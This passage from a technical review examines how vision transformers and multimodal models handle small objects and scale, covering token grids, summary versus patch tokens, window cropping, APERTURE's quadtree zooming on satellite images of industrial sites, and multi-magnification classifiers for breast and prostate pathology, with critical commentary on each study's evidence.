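Enlarging the input also produces more tokens. *FLASHSWIN* (2026) compares two ways of producing a 128 by 128 token grid, using either small tokens on a small input or larger tokens on a larger input. Accuracy on ImageNet was 84.1% and 84.0% respectively, which suggests that the number of tokens matters more than their width in pixels. However, only 6.4% of ImageNet photographs have a shorter side of at least 512 pixels, so most of the larger inputs were enlargements with no extra detail. The paper leaves small lesions and thin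 structures to future work.

The position of the grid also matters. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) points out that moving the grid by a few pixels changes which features it splits, and *SPoT* (2025) adds that no single grid can align with every important feature. A 20-pixel spot at a random position in a grid of 128-pixel tokens has a 29% chance of being split. Halving the token width to 64 pixels helps a spot that stays whole, because the spot then fills four times as much of its token, but it also raises the chance of a split to 53%.

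### Small objects and the summary token

Many vision transformers add one token that collects information from all the others instead of representing a patch of the image. Classifiers often use only this summary token, so a small object can be represented in the image tokens and still have little effect on the predicted class.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *[CLS] is Not Enough*, scored each class in images that contain several kinds of object, once from CLIP's summary token and once from whichever image token gave the class its highest score. The table gives average precision in percent, this time for ranking whole images. The last column gives the result for both scores combined.

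| Object | Summary token | Best image token | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 24.0 | 32.1 | 30.9 |
| Spoon | 17.3 | 31.6 | 23.0 |
| Computer mouse | 11.2 | 51.0 | 16.1 |
| Bottle | 65.6 | 94.1 | 95.6 |
| Flags | 52.1 | 50.4 | 54.7 |
| Giraffe | 99.3 | 95.5 | 99.4 |
| Rainbow | 82.5 | 50.1 | 82.6 |

The best image token worked better for most of the small objects, and the summary worked better for the large ones. A rainbow, for example, is so large that a single token may show only a band of colour.

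The image tokens also needed a better classifier. In unmodified CLIP, taking the best image token gave a mean average precision of 49.2 on COCO, compared with 61.7 from the summary token. The higher scores in the table come after Wang and colleagues reduced the mixing between tokens and replaced CLIP's text descriptions with a classifier learned from unlabelled patches. Very small objects such as forks and remote controls were still difficult, which the team attributes to token size.

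The combined score for the computer mouse is surprisingly low, even though the formula gives 90% of the weight to the image tokens. The likely cause is that, after finding the highest probability for each class, the method applies a softmax, which rescales the values to add up to 1. With COCO's 80 classes and inputs between 0 and 1, the resulting scores for two classes can differ by at most about 0.02, while the summary token's scores can differ by nearly 1. After weighting, the summary token can have about five times as much influence as the image tokens, so evidence for a small object can again be lost in the averaging.

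An object's position can also cause the summary token to miss it. According to *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), the summary token's attention concentrates on the centre of the image. In one example, its attention focused on a table, while the image tokens still carried information about a bottle and a wall socket away from the centre.

*Revisiting Human-in-the-Loop Object Retrieval with Pre-Trained Vision Transformers* (Zaher, Buisson and Joly, 2026) related object size to the number of regions a search system should use. A user searches a large unlabelled collection for images of an object and marks which results are relevant, and the system learns from the marks. The researchers described each image with a single summary, or with 4 or 16 regions, each averaging many tokens.

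| Collection | Objects under 1/16 of the image | Whole image | 4 regions | 16 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 74.7% | 0.628 | 0.676 | 0.711 |
| Pascal VOC | 44.0% | 0.829 | 0.899 | 0.913 |

The last three columns give mean average precision over 25 rounds of feedback. Moving from 4 to 16 regions helped more on COCO, which has more small objects. Zaher and colleagues suggest that object size explains the difference, but the collections also differ in their number of classes, and they did not score small and large objects separately. On Pascal VOC, a smaller collection of everyday photographs, the images returned with 16 regions covered less of each object's visual variety than those returned with 4, scoring 0.559 compared with 0.642. Adding the whole-image summary to the 16 regions raised this score to 0.652 and hardly changed precision.

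### Features that respond to something elsewhere

A transformer can combine distant tokens from its first layer onwards, so a highlighted token is not always the one that caused a feature to respond.

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a feature they named "Despair". It was strongest on a patch of floor in the background, but a pile of spilled pills and a frowning face together caused it. To find such causes, they trace the feature's value back through the autoencoder and the transformer to the patches that contributed to it.

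In an insertion test, the team added patches to a blank image and measured how quickly the feature's value recovered. It recovered faster when they added the patches with the largest traced contributions first than when they added those with the highest values first. The difference was smaller for features that did respond to their own location.

Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features at each layer of a CLIP network. Some features were strongest on tokens away from the part of the image that caused them to activate. These features were rare in the early layers, where all of them belonged to the summary token, and most common at layer 22, where they made up about 14% of those inspected. The researchers judged each case by eye, so the exact share is uncertain.

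Beattie and colleagues also found their butterfly traits at layer 22, but in DINOv3, which was trained differently. If some of its features also respond to distant content, a highlighted piece of wing might not contain the trait that separates the species. Tracing the top features back to the image would test this.

DINOv2 has features that Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" concepts. They are active everywhere except on a particular kind of object, and classifiers use them to recognise that object. A user who saw only the highlighted area would probably name such a concept after the background. For a small defect, nearly the whole image would be highlighted, with a gap at the defect that might be only one token wide.

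### Enlarging parts of the image

Another remedy is to encode parts of the image separately, so that more tokens fall on a small target. *PCLM* applies this to CLIP without retraining it. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PCLM*, do not use a sparse autoencoder. The user instead supplies five images in which the target is outlined. The method averages CLIP's activations over the target to form one prototype and over the background to form another. Each token in a new image then gets the score

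s = (similarity to the target) − (similarity to the background)

The method shrinks the new image to 224 pixels and cuts out nine overlapping windows, each 112 pixels wide. It enlarges each window to 224 pixels and encodes it separately. Each token now covers a square 8 pixels wide in the shrunken image instead of 16, so about four times as many tokens fall on the target. The method then puts the nine score maps back in position and averages them where they overlap.

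Ye and colleagues tested it on 5,047 cases in which the target filled less than 5% of the image. Average precision, now calculated over pixels, rose from 44.3% to 64.0% on Pascal VOC, from 27.7% to 41.7% on COCO and from 24.3% to 36.9% on ADE20K. For targets that filled less than 1% of the image, average precision more than doubled on all three datasets.

A large part of this gain comes from smoothing. The method averages each token's score with those of its neighbours, which blurs the ordinary map over a width of 48 pixels but a window over only 24. The wider blur can easily hide a small target, so Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same 25-pixel smoothing for every map.

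| Input to CLIP | Pascal VOC | COCO | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, 224 pixels | 59.3% | 38.9% | 34.1% |
| Same image enlarged to 448 pixels | 61.5% | 38.7% | 34.8% |
| Original photograph resized to 448 pixels | 62.9% | 40.7% | 36.2% |
| Nine enlarged windows | 66.4% | 43.5% | 38.3% |

With equal smoothing, the windows' gain over the ordinary map fell from 12–20 percentage points to 4–7. Enlarging the whole image to 448 pixels barely helped, even though it gives tokens the same coverage as in the windows, so having more tokens on the target cannot be the whole explanation. CLIP normally receives 224-pixel images, so the team had to interpolate its position information for larger ones, which may have made them harder to process. The windows also remove some competing objects and let the method average several views of the same place.

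All nine windows come from the shrunken image. Starting from the original photograph, which has more detail, helped in the whole-image test. In a comparison using the method's standard smoothing, original photographs resized to 640 pixels scored within 2 points of the windows on the three scene collections and took about the same time. On pet photographs, they scored slightly higher than the windows.

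Processing nine windows took 27.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.3 for a single view. The windows can also remove context that CLIP needs. Precision improved for 84% to 93% of small targets on the three scene collections, but it fell from 59.4% to 1.5% for one narrow chair at the edge of a picture because a person's head and clothing received higher scores. PCLM also assumes that the target is somewhere in the image, and it can locate only traits that a user has already outlined.

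Zaher and colleagues had mixed results from enlarging regions. Using their preferred training scheme and four regions, they got a mean average precision of 0.651 on COCO when they cropped and encoded each region separately, and 0.676 when they averaged tokens from a single pass. They were searching for images rather than locating objects, and their regions did not overlap, so an object on a border would have been split.

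Windows could also be combined with sparse autoencoders, though none of these studies tried it. Cutting the 2,048-pixel butterfly photograph into 64 windows, each 256 pixels wide, would let the network process every window at its original resolution. The 20-pixel spot would then be wider than a 16-pixel token. The autoencoder would probably need retraining on close-up views, some of which might show only wing scales. The photograph would also produce 16,384 tokens instead of 256, and most of the computation would go to plain wing or background. Quadtree zooming is meant to avoid this by subdividing only selected areas.

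## Satellite images and a separate scale for each concept

Quadtree zooming divides an image into quarters, selects one and repeats the process on that quarter until the view is small enough. *APERTURE* (Mondal, Batra and Mall, 2026) uses it to recognise industrial sites in satellite images, with a separate zoom level for each concept. The system may look for a chimney in a view about 250 metres wide, but use the full image, which is 2 kilometres wide, for the layout of the site.

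### A known scale on the ground

A satellite image usually comes with a known ground sample distance, which *Scale-MAE* (2022) defines as the distance between the centres of neighbouring pixels. In the images that Mondal and colleagues used, this distance is about half a metre, so a chimney 20 metres across is about 40 pixels wide at every site.

In an ordinary photograph, an object's width in pixels also depends on the lens and the distance from the camera. A bird 5 metres away looks twice as wide as the same bird 10 metres away, and the file rarely includes the distance. A user who knows only that a beak is 2 centimetres long therefore can't work out how large a crop to cut.

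*Scale-Aware Recognition in Satellite Images under Resource Constraints* (Revankar, Phoo and colleagues, 2024) had already used a language model to choose a resolution for each concept. An Olympic swimming pool, 50 metres long, spans 5 pixels in free Sentinel-2 satellite images and 50 pixels in finer, more expensive images. Finer images are not always better, because a close view of trees may not show whether they belong to a forest or a city park.

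The team first measured which of two image resolutions worked better for each of 40 concepts. The language model then chose the better resolution for all 40, though always choosing the finer one would have been right for 90% of them. The prompt also included 30 of the concepts as worked examples, so only the other ten tested whether the model could choose correctly without being given the answer.

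APERTURE chooses among five crop widths instead of two resolutions, but without such measurements. Mondal and colleagues describe the chosen width as "not an experimentally established optimum". *GeoScope* (2026) notes that none of ten other zoom methods uses a measured limit of the model to decide when to split a view.

### One path through the image

APERTURE is a concept bottleneck model that needs no training images. A language model writes a description of each concept for each type of site and country. It also assigns each concept a home scale, the crop width that should show the concept clearly and include enough of its surroundings.

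A second model, Gemma 4 31B, which accepts images as well as text, does the searching. At each level, it receives the current view divided into four numbered quadrants and picks the one most likely to contain the concept. When the search reaches the home scale, the system crops the selected region from the original image, resizes it to 224 pixels and checks whether the concept is visible.

The score comes from the model's raw scores for the answers "yes" (z₁) and "no" (z₀):

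p(yes) = exp(z₁/τ) / (exp(z₁/τ) + exp(z₀/τ))

Setting τ to 30 makes the result less extreme. The team also prompted the model for a confidence score, but 98.7% of 35,200 answers had a score of at least 0.9. The average score was almost the same for concepts the model labeled present (0.934) and absent (0.933).

The table shows what each home scale means for a full image 4,096 pixels wide. The last two columns give the number of model calls needed for one concept.

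| Home scale | Width on the ground | Ground width of one input pixel | Calls, one path | Calls, every crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 pixels | 2 km | 8.9 m | 1 | 1 |
| 2,048 pixels | 1 km | 4.5 m | 2 | 5 |
| 1,024 pixels | 500 m | 2.2 m | 3 | 21 |
| 512 pixels | 250 m | 1.1 m | 4 | 85 |
| 256 pixels | 125 m | 0.6 m | 5 | 341 |

At the smallest home scale, an exhaustive search checks 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 views. Following one path takes 5 calls, four to choose quadrants and one to ask the final question. Zooming to 512 pixels widens a 20-metre chimney from about 2 pixels to 18 at the model's input.

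APERTURE also asks about the concept in the whole image and blends the two scores:

c = (1 − α) · s_G + α · s_H

where s_G is the score from the whole image, s_H is the score from the home-scale crop, and α is 0.25. If a chimney scores 0.4 in the whole image and 0.8 in the crop, its blended score is 0.5. The score for a type of site is the average over its concepts.

The search takes little compute because it never revisits a choice, so it can't correct a wrong one. If the model chose the right quadrant 80% of the time at each step, it would reach the right 512-pixel crop in 51% of cases. The first choice is probably the hardest, since the model makes it from the least detailed view.

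### Results on 800 industrial sites

To test the system, Mondal and colleagues built a dataset called SiFC, with 800 sites in India, the United States and China. Its six classes are power plants, nuclear power plants, steel plants, oil refineries, sewage treatment plants and liquefied natural gas terminals. Many parts look alike across classes, so a model has to tell the classes apart by their combinations of parts. The table gives macro-F1 scores in percent. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the classes, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. "Class name only" means the model named the type of site without scoring concepts.

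| Model | Class name only | Home-scale crops | Whole image | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.4 | 55.1 | 78.6 | 80.2 |
| GLM-4.6V | 50.1 | 41.0 | 65.0 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 48.3 | 48.5 | 61.8 | 66.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.1 | 74.7 | 92.5 | 95.7 |

Blending improved all four models by 1.5 to 4.8 points, so the gain is unlikely to be specific to one model. But with Gemma, the study's main model, most of the improvement came from concept descriptions, which added 8.2 points to its score with class names alone. Zooming in with home-scale crops added another 1.6. The best earlier method that needs no training scored 69.8, about the same as Gemma with class names alone. The Coarse-to-Fine model, which links patches to the whole image, scored at most 49.9 when trained on two countries and tested on the third.

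Home-scale crops alone did much worse than the whole image, partly because the search sometimes chose the wrong quadrant. When the team kept the three best quadrants at each level instead of one, the crops' score rose from 55.1 to 64.1. The blended score hardly changed (80.1), so the team stayed with the single-quadrant search, which needs less computation.

A crop can also leave out the evidence that identifies a concept. For chimneys in India, the system checks for a thin shadow 150 to 300 metres long in a crop about 250 metres wide. If the chimney is in the middle, at most about 180 metres of shadow fits in the crop, even along the diagonal, so the home scale suits the chimney better than its shadow.

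The wording of the questions may also favour the whole image. The whole-image template describes a concept as "of the kind found at" a named type of site and includes where it should stand, but the home-scale question for individual objects omits both hints. A model that recognises a nuclear plant could answer "yes" for its cooling tower without examining the tower, much as bird models infer grey legs from the species. Asking the same question at both scales would show how much the wording matters.

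Replacing the home scales with one fixed crop width made little difference at the best width, 2,048 pixels, which scored 54.9 compared with 55.1 for the home-scale search. The score fell to 51.1 at 1,024 pixels and 40.6 at 512. This comparison puts small crops at a disadvantage because the team asked all 113 concept questions of every fixed crop, including questions about structures too large to fit in the smaller ones. Scoring small and large concepts separately would be a better test of whether the home scales suit them.

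Mondal and colleagues also tried crops on 600 bird photographs from 20 species, which have no natural scale. Macro-F1 was 62.5 with the whole image alone, 65.8 after adding 4 crops and 64.2 after adding 16. Crops alone reached only 35.2. LaZSL, an earlier method that compares random crops with descriptions, scored 68.7. The team attributes LaZSL's lead to its random crops, which they say suit images without a natural scale. But LaZSL also uses CLIP instead of Gemma, and CLIP did much better from species names alone (57.7 against 34.6), so the crops may not be the reason.

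### Questions that need detail and questions that need context

A single average can hide opposite effects on different kinds of question. *Look Where It Matters* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for each kind separately, using a small model that answers questions about satellite and aerial images. It compares the whole image, shrunk to fit the model, with three ways of choosing one region. The table gives accuracy in percent on 2,000 questions.

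| View | Rural or urban | Shape | Colour | All eight kinds | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 58.8 | 23.7 | 43.3 | 24.6 | 2.9 |
| Best tile, 224 pixels wide | 47.3 | 33.3 | 46.8 | 26.2 | 175.9 |
| Best cell of a 3 by 3 grid | 54.7 | 22.4 | 49.5 | 25.4 | 7.6 |
| Best region after repeated zooming | 54.7 | 35.8 | 41.4 | 27.3 | 66.2 |

Small patches helped the model recognise shapes but made it worse at telling rural from urban scenes. Colour was easiest to recognise with medium-sized patches. No single patch size was best for every question, which supports the idea that each concept has its own best scale, although APERTURE's own results are weak evidence for it.

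Zhou and colleagues recovered the lost context without blending scores by keeping several regions and placing them on a small canvas in roughly their original positions. Accuracy on rural and urban scenes rose to 59.5%, slightly higher than with the whole image, and accuracy on shapes rose to 37.1%.

They also used a larger model to test how many regions the search should follow. Following only the best region gave 28.9%, following every region above a threshold gave 31.2%, and always following two gave 28.2%. Following more regions does not always help, because some of the additional regions contain distractions.

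### Erasing parts of an industrial site

It also matters for an explanation whether the concept scores depend on the parts they refer to. Mondal and colleagues took 15 images of each type of site and edited out three characteristic parts, one after another. At coal power plants, they removed the chimney, then the cooling towers, then the coal stockpile. The table shows how far the correct class's score fell below its value for the intact image, averaged over the six classes.

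| Score | One part erased | Two parts | Three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Whole image | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Home-scale crops | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Blend | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

Home-scale crops responded most strongly to the first missing part. The blend, which classified best, responded no more than the whole image did. The explanation a user gets from the blend's concept scores therefore depends mainly on the wide view, even for concepts the system zoomed in to find.

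The crops' low weight explains most of this. With α at 0.25, the whole image supplies three quarters of each blended score. The team reports that classification is about equally good for any α between 0.2 and 0.5, so raising α to 0.5 should make the blended score respond more to missing parts with little loss of accuracy.

The weight can't explain the whole result, however. If all three scores covered the same concepts, the blend's drop would lie between the other two, at about 0.055 after one part and 0.49 after three. The reported values are 0.04 and 0.43. The likely reason is that the test averages only over concepts that scored above 0.5 on the intact image. A concept can pass that threshold for one score and miss it for another, so the three averages may cover different concepts.

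A larger drop is also not always better. There are 113 questions for six classes, or about 19 per class. If erasing the chimney changed its score from 1 to 0 and left the others unchanged, the average over 19 concepts would fall by 0.05. With only ten concepts present, it would fall by 0.10. All the first-step results are therefore consistent with a sensible response to one missing part, and a very large drop could mean that unrelated concepts had changed too. Reporting the chimney's score separately from the others would show whether they had, much as Raman and colleagues did for bird parts.

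The team also did not erase an unimportant area of similar size as a control, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the editing itself. For steel plants, erasing all three parts lowered the blended score by only 0.06. The system may have recognised these plants by other parts or by their general appearance.

Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that good performance still depends on the whole-image score. They write, "Ideally, for component-level interpretability, home-scale evidence alone should suffice." They plan to look for ways to rely less on the wider context.

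### A separate magnification for each diagnostic criterion

Pathologists also use different scales for different features. They examine individual cells to distinguish usual ductal hyperplasia, a harmless overgrowth in the breast, from atypical ductal hyperplasia. The cells of the atypical form look much the same as those of low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer, so pathologists distinguish these two mainly by how far the lesion extends. The usual limit for the atypical form is about 2 millimetres or two duct spaces.

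Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, used 547 scanned slides to test whether choosing a better magnification would improve such diagnoses. Each slide is far too large for a network to process at once, so the usual approach is to cut it into tiles, encode them and learn how much attention to give each one. At 20× magnification, a 224-pixel tile is only about 0.11 millimetres wide, so a 2-millimetre lesion is about 18 tiles across.

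When the team classified regions that experts had already outlined, higher magnification helped up to 20×. Averaged over four encoders, the AUC rose from 0.75 at 2.5× to 0.83 at 20× for distinguishing usual from atypical hyperplasia, and from 0.80 to 0.88 for distinguishing atypical hyperplasia from carcinoma in situ. Neither improved further at 40×. For the first distinction, the team also covered the area of a 20× tile with the finer 40× pixels. This did not help either, so the loss of context at 40× does not explain why the added detail brought no improvement.

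The team retrained a whole-slide classifier at 5×, 10× and 20×, and its ability to separate atypical hyperplasia from carcinoma in situ stayed about the same. At 20×, the classifier for outlined regions had an AUC 0.20 higher than the whole-slide classifier (95% interval 0.10 to 0.29). The whole-slide classifier seems to lack a measure of how much lesion there is, which no single magnification provides.

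Hernandez and colleagues then built a classifier that assesses each criterion at its own magnification and measures the area of suspicious tissue. Its AUC for the same distinction was 0.11 higher (0.03 to 0.19) than the ordinary classifier's. This is the closest parallel to home scales, but the new classifier also learned from the experts' outlines, which the ordinary one did not. The gain may therefore come from the outlines, the area measurement or the separate scales.

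These experiments test classifiers rather than explanation methods, but the study includes a removal test with a control that the satellite study lacks. Hernandez and colleagues deleted the tiles containing the lesion that determined a slide's label, and in a separate run deleted the same number of random tiles. Removing carcinoma in situ lowered the predicted probability of malignancy by 0.04 to 0.05 more than removing random tiles did. Removing atypical lesions did not lower the score for the correct category, so an explanation that left out an atypical lesion might describe the classifier correctly.

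Small lesions also had less effect on larger slides. The team inserted the same region of flat epithelial atypia, another subtle lesion, into benign slides of different sizes. The region raised the probability of atypia, but each doubling of the background reduced that rise by 0.011 to 0.014.

How a classifier combines scales can matter more than which scales it uses. *Multi-scale Fusion of Fast Vision Mamba and Foundation Model Features* (Zhang, Yu and Simonge, 2026) graded prostate tissue from patches 256, 512 and 1,024 pixels wide. The best single width had a macro-F1 of 0.796. Averaging the predictions from all three widths gave only 0.747, while a network that learned to combine their features reached 0.874. For the rarest and most severe pattern, which made up about 0.5% of the patches, F1 was 0.661 with the best single width, 0.535 with averaging and 0.784 with the learned combination.

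This is also a test of classification, but APERTURE uses a similar fixed average, with the same α for a chimney and a coal yard. Learning a separate weight for each concept might make better use of the crops, but it would require labelled images, which APERTURE was designed not to need.
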